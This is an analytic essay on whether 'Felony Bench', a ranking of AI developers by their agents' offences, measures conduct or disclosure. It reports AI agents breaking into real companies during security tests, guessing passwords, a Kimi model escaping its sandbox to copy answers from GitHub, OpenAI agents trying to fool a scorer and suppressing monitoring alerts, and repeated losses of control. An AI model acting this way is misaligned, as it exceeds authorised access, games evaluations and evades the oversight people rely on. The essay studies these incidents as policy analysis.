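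This grouping may be too strict for Anthropic. Its three break-ins involved different models and targets, and they appear together in Felony Bench because Anthropic announced them together. But they shared a cause, the open internet connection. Counting them separately would give Anthropic 5 groups and a p-value of about 0.06, still above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The groups may not be fully independent either. IST points out that the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's break-ins and the British tests all involved disabled safeguards, no real-time monitoring and some route to the internet. The industry's testing habits in 2026 may explain as much of the table as any difference between companies.

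Most of the dates are announcement dates, which obscures this clustering and makes the crimes look like a sudden wave. Every row falls between 21 July and 9 August, but Anthropic's earliest break-in happened in April.

Clustering matters more than the other problems because it reduces the amount of evidence. Better severity weights or exposure figures would make a comparison fairer, but there would still be only three groups of incidents. With so few independent events, a test could easily miss even a large difference, so a p-value of 0.25 doesn't show that Anthropic and Google are equally safe.

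Google's count was zero until the news about Gemini. Gemini's three break-ins came from another Irregular test, so they add one group. The comparison is now 3 groups to 1, and two identical companies would produce a split at least that uneven more than 60% of the time.

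## Do companies that look harder and report more score worse?

The list of incidents is almost certainly incomplete, and the calculations so far don't account for this. The missing incidents may be spread unevenly among the companies. Criminologists use the term "dark figure" for offences that never enter any record. In a count of crimes by AI developers, the size of the dark figure depends on whether anyone searches the agents' records and whether the people who find something publish it.

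### How the 17 points became public

| Points in the August table | Who found the incident | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 1 (Hugging Face) | Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced the attack; OpenAI said five days later that the agents were its own |
| OpenAI, 4 (further accounts) | OpenAI, while investigating the attack | OpenAI's update |
| Anthropic, 3 | Anthropic, in its review of old test runs | Anthropic's report |
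| Anthropic, 4, and OpenAI, 2 (British tests) | AISI's security monitoring | AISI's report |
| OpenAI, 1 (website break-in) | Irregular | OpenAI's statement |
| Meta, 1 | Apparently Irregular | Unnamed sources spoke to a reporter, then Meta confirmed it |
| Anthropic, 1 (gym bookings) | Unclear | Australian news report |

Nine of Felony Bench's 17 points depend on a developer's own disclosure, and six depend on AISI's. If OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had disclosed nothing, the total would have been two, and the attack on Hugging Face would have had no known culprit.

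Anthropic's review probably helped to uncover incidents that went on its competitors' records as well as its own. Hugging Face's discovery of its intruder eventually led to OpenAI's admission, which prompted the review. Anthropic told Irregular what it had found, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI about a similar break-in. Constantin (2026) reported in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular had notified all the affected developers in late July and regarded the break-ins at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google as one issue.

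Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in these incidents was that the agents "weren't being monitored". If that is right, no company was likely to notice an incident when it happened, and much of what the table lists was found by later searches.

### Google and Moonshot

Google's score was 0 on 21 August, although it had known for about three weeks that Gemini had broken into three companies. 凤凰网科技's *Gemini入侵三家公司，谷歌为何数月后才披露？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Wall Street Journal's story, says that Google disclosed the break-ins only after the newspaper contacted it in September. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google thought the hacks did not require public disclosure.

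The Chinese summary also says, probably mistakenly, that Irregular told Google in May, which would make the silence much longer. The break-ins happened in May, but an Irregular spokesperson told Sabin that the labs heard in late July. Anthropic also wrote that neither it nor Irregular had known about the open internet connection before Anthropic's own review.

Google defended staying quiet by arguing that Gemini stopped each time it realised a company was real, so its behaviour was not "misalignment" (a model acting against what people intended). Google compared the model to ethical hackers who report flaws through reward programmes. The comparison is weak, because companies invite those hackers in, and none of these three had invited Gemini. In one case, Gemini guessed passwords until it got into a protected system. Anthropic's research model had also stopped when it recognised a real target,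 but Anthropic published the case and received a point for it. Kai Chen, who leads alignment work at OpenAI, told the Journal that a finding can be worth sharing even if it caused no harm and revealed no wider pattern.

TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests, and Google kept it quiet* (2026) reports that Google said the victims had been told and no damage had been done, but did not name the companies or the version of Gemini. Google's reported statements do not mention searching its other test records, although Anthropic had urged other labs to do reviews like its own. Even a corrected score of 3 would therefore count only what one contractor found.

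Less is known about Moonshot. Its 0 comes with a note about a test of Kimi K3 by Frontier Security, an American start-up. The model was supposed to solve hacking problems in a sandbox, but it could still reach the code-sharing site GitHub and downloaded the answers from there. 每日经济新闻's *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026) reports that Frontier Security questioned the model's internal safeguards, while AISI blamed the way the start-up had set up AISI's test environment. Moonshot declined to comment. It doesn't appear to have said whether it has reviewed its own test runs, so its 0 could mean that it behaved well, didn't look for incidents or didn't disclose them.

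### A model of the score

A simple formula shows how much this can matter:

recorded offences = true offences × chance found × chance disclosed

Suppose one developer's agents commit 10 offences in a year. The developer searches its records carefully, so it has a 90% chance of finding each one, and it publishes 90% of what it finds. Its expected score is 10 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1. A second developer's agents commit 40 offences. It finds 20% of them and publishes 10% of those, so its expected score is 40 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.8. The second developer has four times as many offences but about a tenth of the score. If its published count follows a Poisson distribution, it would show no offences in about 45% of years.

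The formula also makes a company look worse when it gets better at finding offences. If a developer doubles its chance of finding an offence and changes nothing else, its expected score doubles.

The formula simplifies real cases. People are more likely to notice a serious break-in than a trivial one, and a victim, an evaluator or a journalist can disclose what the developer would have kept quiet. But a score is still only one number, and the formula has three unknowns, so finding the true number of offences requires separate evidence about how many go undetected.

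### Estimating hidden fraud

For ordinary crime, statisticians get this evidence from surveys that ask people about crimes committed against them, including those they never reported. Such surveys would work badly here because victims often don't know they are victims. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the break-in.

The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales faced a similar problem in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), since investors can't report a fraud they don't know about. The economists looked for a time when people suddenly searched for fraud much harder than usual, and chose the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that had audited the energy company Enron. After Enron's fraud came to light in 2001, Andersen lost its business, and its clients had to hire new auditors. These auditors had good reason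 to check the old accounts carefully, since they didn't want to be blamed for Andersen's mistakes.

Let F be the share of companies committing fraud, d the normal chance that a fraud comes to light, and D the higher chance for Andersen's former clients. Then:

exposed fraud among other companies = F × d

exposed fraud among Andersen's former clients = F × D

Dividing the first line by the second removes F and leaves d ÷ D. Since D is at most 1, d can be no higher than this ratio. Dyck and colleagues got a ratio of about one third, so at least two thirds of frauds normally stay hidden. They estimated that about 10% of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a 95% interval of 7% to 14%.

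The method assumes that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies before the collapse. The economists looked for a difference and did not find one large enough to explain the result. But if Andersen's clients had been committing fraud one and a half times as often as other companies, the estimated share of frauds normally detected would rise from 33% to 50%. The method also assumes that the new scrutiny found every fraud. If it found only 80% of them, the estimate would fall from 33% to about 27%.

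Irregular's case is a little like Andersen's, because a failure at one supplier led people to examine several of its clients at once. The difference is that Irregular's open connection helped cause the break-ins as well as reveal them. All four developers that Irregular has confirmed as affected had break-ins, but this doesn't show how many break-ins would turn up in tests that another contractor had set up properly.

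Anthropic's review is a cleaner but very small example. It found three incidents, none of which ordinary monitoring had caught. If monitoring had a 63% chance of catching each one, it would miss all three about 5% of the time. Three misses therefore rule out a very good detection rate, but not a mediocre one. The incidents also shared a cause, which makes the evidence weaker. A proper estimate would need the same search at several companies, including some with no known incidents.

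### Registers of AI incidents

Several organisations keep lists of AI incidents, and most of these lists start with published material. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm involving AI. The OECD, an international organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor based on news articles.

OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerabilities Exposed Users to Data Theft Risks* (2025) is a typical entry in the monitor. Researchers found three flaws in Gemini products, and Google fixed them after the researchers disclosed them. The entry's summary is marked as AI-generated. A count of entries by company would add one to Google's total because outsiders looked for flaws and reported them.

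The *Google Cloud* page in the other register, the AI Incident Database, lists a case that Google itself made public. Google had sued a network that it accused of using Gemini and other AI tools to build phishing sites for text-message scams. The case appears under a Google product even though Google brought the lawsuit.

Researchers can use these registers to show that a type of incident has happened and to find examples of it, but not to measure how often it happens or to tell which company is worse. A famous company probably has more entries than an obscure one with the same conduct.

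METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a more specialised list of cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In June 2026 it had 44 cases, 24 of them from public documents. Of those 24, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and the other three came from an OpenAI blog post. Ranking developers by these counts would make Anthropic look far worse than everyone else, mainly because it publishes long system cards.

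The rest of the list is also incomplete. Eighteen cases came from METR's own tests, where its staff had found more than 100 cheating solutions and picked the most interesting. Companies supplied the last two anonymously. METR warns that it cannot rule out "much more severe incidents" that companies did not report or did not catch.

No agent in the 44 cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases. That is reassuring only about those cases, because an agent that had erased the evidence would be very unlikely to appear on the list.

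### What the law makes companies report

Reporting laws could replace some of this voluntary disclosure, but the current ones leave large gaps.

| Law | Deadline | Did it cover the Hugging Face attack? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A state official said no |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Not in force until 1 January 2027; same definition of an incident as California's |
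| Article 55 of the EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | Uncertain, but OpenAI reported it |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). It covers only models that a company develops or operates at least partly in New York (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026).

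Arnold and Llerena (2026) write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the Hugging Face attack arguably triggered no reporting duty under either law or under a similar one in Illinois. All three laws define a critical safety incident using the same four categories. Three of the categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury, and so do not apply.

The remaining category has three conditions. The model must have used deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must have happened outside a test designed to produce that behaviour. It must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In August, METR found that the agents had tried to fool the scorer, which made the deception condition much easier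 to meet. The test was meant to measure hacking, so the second condition is arguably met too. The third is the hardest to meet, because an attack with no injuries and limited financial damage is far less severe than the catastrophes the law describes, and a company can easily argue that it proves little about them.

Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. METR had not yet published its findings. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

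California's reporting deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, so it never starts for a company that never searches its records. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, which the Institute for Law & AI published alongside recommendations for changing SB 53, is most useful on this problem, which Felony Bench cannot address. The institute wants developers to have a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. It also wants them to report any autonomous cyberattack by a model, even if it does no harm.

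Even if every company fully complied with the present law, the reports would not be enough to rank the companies. A report needs to include little more than the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies, and the public sees only an annual aggregate.

The EU AI Act has a different weakness in its definition of the "serious incidents" that Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to report. The definition was written for finished AI systems and covers death, serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Lawyers seem to read "property" as physical objects, which would exclude copied code. The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they don't bind the courts.

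It is also unclear whether the Act covers models that a company never puts on the European market. The prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release. GPT-5.6 Sol went on sale on 9 July, during the episode.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office anyway. According to the Institute for Law & AI, OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident in May, when its agents flooded the software library with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI has not said whether it reported the June break-in at an Australian government health portal. It may have had a defensible reason under the same law both for reporting the Hugging Face attack and for not reporting the RubyGems incident.

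### Does a ranking discourage disclosure?

Arnold and Llerena warn that while reporting stays voluntary, companies that share information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. Publicly ranking companies by their crimes adds to that penalty. Two rules of thumb predict that the ranking would then become less reliable. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it to control people. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued a few years later that the more a number is used to make decisions, the more people will corrupt both the number and the activity it is meant to track.

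Some of the best evidence comes from police in England and Wales. In *Crime-recording: making the victim count* (2014), their official inspectorate estimated that forces were failing to record 19% of the crimes people reported to them, or more than 800,000 a year. For sexual offences, the figure was 26%. In the same year a parliamentary committee, in *Caught Red-Handed*, blamed numerical targets for much of the misrecording. The inspectors put more weight on poor training and supervision, though they also found that pressure to perform had distorted some decisions.

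Inspectors kept checking, and by the early 2020s police forces were recording about 92% of reported crimes. Recorded violence rose sharply during those years, and government statisticians attributed much of the rise to better recording. A force could therefore easily appear to have more dangerous streets because it had started recording crime more honestly.

It is less clear that Felony Bench has had any such effect. OpenAI and Anthropic made their main disclosures in July, before the site existed, and Google's silence also began before then. A joke website puts much less pressure on an executive than a target puts on a police chief whose career depends on it. The site may even encourage disclosure, because a high score also advertises a capable model. *While American AI Models Race to Commit Felonies, China’s Kimi Broke Out* (2026) repeats an online joke that it looks bad for a company if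 its AI hasn't committed a cybercrime yet. The police evidence would become a much better guide if customers, insurers or regulators used the score to make decisions.

Aviation deals with the problem by protecting people who report. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to send accounts of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes names before sharing the reports. NASA runs this Aviation Safety Reporting System because crews were reluctant to confess to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can take away their licences. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days can generally avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. NASA has received more than two million reports, which shows that people will use such a scheme but not how many would have reported without the protection.

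The Institute for Law & AI suggests a similar protected reporting scheme for AI developers in Europe. But such a scheme would conflict with a crime count. Pilots' protection does not cover criminal offences, which are what a felony ranking is supposed to count. The reports are also useful partly because nobody can trace them to an airline or a pilot. NASA itself cautions against using the number of reports to estimate how often something happens, because reporting is voluntary.

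### Giving outsiders the same access

A defender of ranking could reply that outsiders should do the searching instead of the companies. If the same outsiders searched every developer's records in the same way and published what they found, an incident would have roughly the same chance of being found and disclosed at any developer. Differences in the score would then reflect conduct more closely.

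Anthropic and OpenAI both involved outsiders after the summer's incidents, but on different terms. When Anthropic disclosed its three break-ins in July, it was discussing an independent review with METR, which would see all the transcripts and be able to run the models involved.

OpenAI set a much narrower scope when METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack. It limited them to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular behaviour in May. Mission Local reports that the investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Such an investigation can explain a known incident but is poorly suited to finding others. An assessor who could read every transcript at one company but only 18 days of activity at another would be more likely to find incidents at the first, so a comparison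 would again penalise the more open company.

The number of crimes found also depends on how many runs are searched. Six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed involved a break-in. An assessor who read 1,000 of them at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. For a 95% chance, the assessor would have needed to read more than 55,000. Outsiders would therefore have to use automated searches or concentrate on the riskiest tests, and use the same method at every company. They would also need to publish how many runs they had searched, including at companies where they found nothing.

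## Does the legal record measure the company or the enforcer?

A score could count only recorded legal outcomes, such as charges, convictions, fines and settlements. It would depend less on what companies choose to disclose, and not at all on Felpix's judgement of what qualifies. But officials decide which cases to pursue, and victims, lawyers and judges affect how those cases end.

### After the Hugging Face attack

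Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the FBI heard about the attack before OpenAI noticed what its agents were doing.

After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he saw no malicious intent, and OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that, instead of suing, Delangue asked OpenAI to release the agents' records to researchers and provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence.

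American prosecutors can bring charges without the victim's consent. In July, The Record said it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Even if the company didn't, a prosecutor would find it harder to prove intent when the victim has publicly said there was none.

Other people were less forgiving.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 August | Fifteen state attorneys general | Letter demanding that OpenAI preserve records and stop the tests |
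| 24 August | Alabama | Subpoena |
| 10 September | Republican-led US Senate | News of an investigation |
| 29 September | LASST, a New York non-profit | Private lawsuit |
| 30 September | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others |
| By 2 October | California | Subpoena |
| By 2 November | Delaware | Subpoena |
| 16 November | California | Civil lawsuit |

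As of early December 2026, no federal prosecutor appears to have charged OpenAI or its staff over the attack. OpenAI's total for this episode would be 0 if we counted charges, 2 if we counted lawsuits, and 3 if we counted state subpoenas.

A subpoena is an order to hand over information, and innocent companies receive them too. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) is investigating whether OpenAI broke consumer-protection laws, not whether it committed a hacking offence. According to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*, six of the subpoena's sixteen requests also copy the August letter almost word for word, so counting the letter and the subpoena separately would count one complaint twice.

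Delaware had already reviewed OpenAI before it issued its subpoena. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) announced that the state's attorney general had no objection to the company's new corporate structure, after a review that lasted more than a year and, she said, secured action on safety. A year later, her department was investigating the company, according to Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026). Delaware had this history with OpenAI because the company began as a Delaware non-profit and state attorneys general supervise charities, a kind of supervision Google has never had.

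The private lawsuit comes closest to accusing OpenAI of a crime. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) explains that LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's anti-hacking law, which is part of the state's penal code. LASST sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which lets private groups sue a business for breaking other laws if they lost money as a result. LASST says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the attack. It is asking for a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without authorisation, but not for damages. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit".

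LASST also relies on AB 316, a California law that bars companies from arguing in their defense that an AI caused the harm on its own. LASST would still have to prove that OpenAI had the knowledge the anti-hacking law requires. If LASST won, a judge would have found that OpenAI broke a criminal law, but under the lower standard of proof for civil cases, so a count of convictions would still be zero.

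### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on two claims, that it created a public nuisance and that it misled users and the public about its testing, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). He did not accuse the company of hacking. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with public rights, and states have used the doctrine against makers of lead paint and opioids. Neither claim requires proof that anyone at OpenAI intended a break-in, so California could win without showing that a hacking offence took place.

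The case has already produced information that no outsider had. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, but it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents, according to YAC News' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face AI agent attack* (2026). If both figures use the same definition, the public knew of at most about a third of the incidents. The figures come from one side's complaint, and an agent can escape control without affecting an outsider. But Stanciuc also reports that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems. Under Felpix's rule, that could add dozens of points to OpenAI's 8.

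Other developers may have similar numbers that nobody has forced them to reveal. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, complained that Bonta had chosen to "single out" one company when all the big labs had found the same problem (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Pusateri has a point, because Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models also broke into real companies, and none of those developers appears to face a state lawsuit over it. OpenAI's openness also gave Bonta more to quote against it. The complaint cites the company's October report that agents working inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts, and its later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise.

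But the cases aren't equal. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored warnings for six weeks beforehand. He also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoena poorly, though press accounts of the reply differ. Stanciuc describes a reply of mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents, while YAC News describes a 14-page letter and no documents. OpenAI says it has been transparent with his office. Bonta could therefore have chosen OpenAI because it behaved worst, because its case was the most famous, or because it had published the most evidence, and the lawsuit would add one to OpenAI's score whatever his reason.

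If California wins, the penalty will depend on how the court counts violations. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalty would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000. But in a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopaedia sales, California's Supreme Court counted violations of a similar law by the number of people who heard the false claims. If OpenAI had misled a million users, counting this way would bring the penalty to $5 billion.

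### Who comes first

The ranking of AI developers changes almost completely with the outcome counted.

| Outcome counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Criminal convictions over AI | No leading developer appears to have one |
| Known criminal investigations over AI | OpenAI in Florida; X and its chatbot Grok in France |
| States suing over chatbot harms | OpenAI, sued by at least eight |
| Largest settlement over AI | Anthropic, $1.5 billion; then Meta, $1.4 billion |
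| Largest payment to a US regulator on any subject | Meta, $5 billion for privacy violations in 2019 |

Florida is investigating OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged role in a shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* reports the state's theory. Under Florida law, anyone who "aids, abets or counsels" a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it, and officials argued that ChatGPT would face a murder charge if it were a person. Attorney General James Uthmeier admitted that this was "uncharted territory". Because ChatGPT isn't a person, prosecutors would have to show a guilty mind at OpenAI.

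The criminal inquiry began in April 2026. In June, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in civil court, according to Tom's Hardware. The ten counts include negligence and strict liability (PPC Land, 2026), neither of which requires intent. A state that can choose between an untested murder theory and an ordinary negligence claim has good reason to choose negligence, and a count of convictions would then miss the case. Florida also seeks up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's figure, so a ranking by fines would depend partly on which state sued.

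Paris prosecutors opened an investigation into X, Elon Musk's social network, in 2025. They later extended it to the chatbot Grok over Holocaust denial and sexual deepfakes, among other things, and police searched X's Paris offices in February 2026. Denying the Holocaust is a crime in France but not in the United States, so the same reply could be evidence of an offence in one country and legal in the other.

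Both settlements concern older conduct, and neither came from a criminal case. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries in 2021 and 2022. Meta settled for $1.4 billion with Texas, which had accused Facebook of capturing people's facial data without permission when it suggested whom to tag in photographs. Neither company admitted wrongdoing. Google paid Texas $1.375 billion in 2025 over several privacy claims, one of which also involved biometric data. Whoever compiles the tally has to decide whether to count that as an AI case. If it counts, Google ranks just behind Meta.

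OpenAI would have appeared in this ranking too. Italy's data protection authority fined it €15 million in 2024 over ChatGPT's use of personal data, but an Italian court later annulled the fine. A tally last updated before the annulment would still include the fine.

### Counting lawsuits instead

Lawsuits are much more common than convictions and so provide more data, but their number depends on more than a company's conduct. OpenAI would probably have the most lawsuits from people who say a chatbot injured them or a relative. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) describes seven such cases, with claims including wrongful death and assisted suicide. The same two organisations filed all seven at once, so the number partly reflects how many clients they had found. It also reflects ChatGPT's very large number of users.

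Copyright cases have even stranger counting problems. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024), a site that tracks them, had counted 80 by 7 February 2026. The eightieth was a case against the chipmaker NVIDIA that the plaintiff had already dropped. Another was a claim against OpenAI that a court had split from a lawsuit against Anthropic, which raised the count without any new accusation against OpenAI. The list also includes *Google v. SerpApi*, in which the AI developer is the plaintiff.

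Anyone who can pay the filing fee can start a lawsuit, so the number of lawsuits mainly shows how many people have a grievance and a lawyer. Counting judgments would make more sense, but most of these cases are too recent to have reached one.

### Similar conduct, different endings

The piracy cases show that similar conduct can lead to very different legal outcomes. Like Anthropic, Meta had downloaded books from pirate libraries to train its models. In June 2025, two judges in the same federal court in California ruled on the companies' cases within days of each other. William Alsup held that Anthropic could train on books but had no right to build a permanent library of pirated copies. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on training, and wrote that the authors suing it had made the wrong arguments. A narrower claim that Meta had shared pirated files with other downloaders continued.

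Alsup then let the authors sue Anthropic on behalf of everyone whose books were in the pirate libraries. American copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that someone deliberately copies, even if the owner lost nothing. With roughly half a million works in the case, Anthropic risked bankruptcy at trial, so it settled for about $3,000 per work, or $1.5 billion in total. Only thirteen authors had sued Meta, which paid them nothing. Much of the difference therefore came from the lawyers' arguments and the number of people they represented, rather than from what the companies had done.

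In criminal cases, prosecutors have even more control over the result. They can decline cases they could win, and their priorities change with their instructions. *DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (Crowell & Moring, 2022) describes one such change. In May 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge "good faith security research" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy took effect immediately and didn't require a vote in Congress. The same research could therefore add to a count of crimes before the change but not after it.

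This policy would be a poor fit for OpenAI, which might try to rely on it because it was running a security test. The policy protects people who look for flaws to get them fixed, but the agents went into Hugging Face to help themselves cheat.

Large companies can also resolve a criminal case without a conviction. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file a charge but put it on hold, usually for about three years, and drop it if the company pays a penalty and makes the promised reforms. Under a non-prosecution agreement, prosecutors never file a charge. Google signed a non-prosecution agreement in 2011 and gave up $500 million over adverts that had helped Canadian pharmacies ship prescription drugs illegally to American customers. Google had knowingly accepted the adverts for years, but the case adds nothing to a count of its convictions.

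In 2021 the aircraft maker Boeing signed a deferred prosecution agreement over misleading regulators about the 737 MAX, two of which had crashed and killed 346 people. In 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms of the plea. The department, by then under a new president, switched to a non-prosecution agreement in 2025, and the judge dismissed the charge. Boeing's conviction count very nearly rose to 1 but stayed at 0, although the facts about the 737 MAX were the same throughout.

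Cases also take years. Texas sued Meta in 2022 over a feature that Facebook had introduced more than a decade earlier, and settled in 2024. California was unusually fast in suing four months after the attack. A developer with a bad record in 2026 might have been careless in 2021 and reformed since, and another might have a perfect record because prosecutors have not yet acted on last summer's events.

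An allegation can stay unresolved because nobody with the power to enforce the law acts on it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, California's AI safety law, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that the company's own safety framework required for a model with such strong hacking skills. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods. Only California's attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. His office doesn't appear to have brought a case over the release, but that doesn't settle who was right, because the office may have agreed with OpenAI, thought the case too weak, or been busy with something else.

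### Politics

Most state attorneys general are elected, and a lawsuit against a famous AI company is good publicity. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) uses language very unlike a court's. It says the AI "weaponized itself" and accuses OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight", although OpenAI had some oversight that failed.

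Party politics doesn't explain the pattern very well, though. The fifteen officials behind that letter are Republicans, and so is Senator Josh Hawley, who questioned OpenAI (Solender and Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). Bonta and Delaware's Kathy Jennings are Democrats. Having officials from both parties pursue the same company makes a personal or partisan grudge less likely, but they could all have been responding to the same headlines.

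Federal prosecutors, by contrast, answer to the president's administration. Duball notes in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the investigations were increasing just as the big developers began adopting a self-regulatory safety framework from President Trump. The lack of charges doesn't show that the government went easy on companies it was negotiating with. The difficulty of proving that anyone at OpenAI intended the access would be enough to explain it, and the FTC, another federal body, did open an investigation.

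Companies also urge enforcers to act against each other. According to an article carried by ArcaMax, OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, accused Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg of colluding to undermine OpenAI. The accusation was connected to a letter that Bonta's office said it was reviewing. If such complaints led to investigations, ranking companies by investigations would partly measure how determined their rivals were.

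### Is it at least fair to the accused?

Someone could accept all of this and still prefer legal outcomes. To convict a company, prosecutors have to prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt, and the company can challenge the evidence and appeal, whereas Felpix needs only a link to add a point. Several of the 17 points on Felony Bench would probably not lead to a conviction at trial, including the one for GPT-5.6 Sol's exposed server, which nobody is known to have used. Calling a company a felon is a serious accusation, and reserving the word for convicted companies would prevent its use in cases that could not be proved in court.

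This is a good argument for using the word carefully, but a weaker one for using convictions as a score. It also applies only to convictions and contested judgments. A subpoena or a lawsuit is an untested accusation, and a settlement usually means that both sides preferred to avoid a court's decision. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement is the largest over AI, and no jury decided what the company owed.

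A ranking based on convictions can also be unfair even when every trial is fair. Suppose two developers each commit 50 offences, and every prosecution ends in a correct conviction. If prosecutors pursue one in five of the first company's offences and one in fifty of the second's, the first gets 10 convictions and the second gets 1, so the first ranks worse although both committed the same number of offences.

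A judgment against OpenAI in either of the California cases would be much better evidence about its conduct than a row on Felony Bench. But it would not help compare OpenAI with Google. Google's model broke into three companies in May, and nobody appears to have taken Google to court over it.

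## What happened when other companies were scored by their offences?

The American sociologist Edwin Sutherland published the first large count of offences by major companies in *White Collar Crime* (1949). The book covered the 70 largest manufacturing, mining and trading corporations in the United States, but identified them only by numbers and letters. In the preface, Sutherland explained that scientists often conceal the identity of living offenders, and that he wanted to test a theory of crime without singling out particular firms. Galliher and Guess (2009) attribute the omission to the publisher's lawyers, who feared that companies would sue over being called criminals for conduct that mostly hadn't led to convictions.

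Sutherland traced each company through its whole history, about 45 years on average, and counted every "adverse decision", an official ruling that it had broken the law. He found 980, an average of 14 per company, and all but two companies had at least two. Simpson (2019) points out in *Reimagining Sutherland 80 years after white-collar crime* that only 158 of the decisions (16%) came from criminal courts. The rest came mostly from civil courts and administrative commissions such as the Federal Trade Commission.

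The companies' names first appeared in an unabridged edition, Sutherland (1983), more than 30 years after his death. The meatpackers Armour and Swift had the most decisions against them, up to 50 each, and Pittsburgh Coal had the fewest, with one.

### Is a civil ruling a crime?

Sutherland had to justify calling the other 84% of the decisions crimes. *Is "White Collar Crime" Crime?* (Sutherland, 1945) had already made the argument for a smaller set of 547 decisions, using two tests. The law must describe the act as harmful to society, and it must provide a penalty. The act is a crime even if nobody imposes the penalty, just as a thief on probation has still committed theft.

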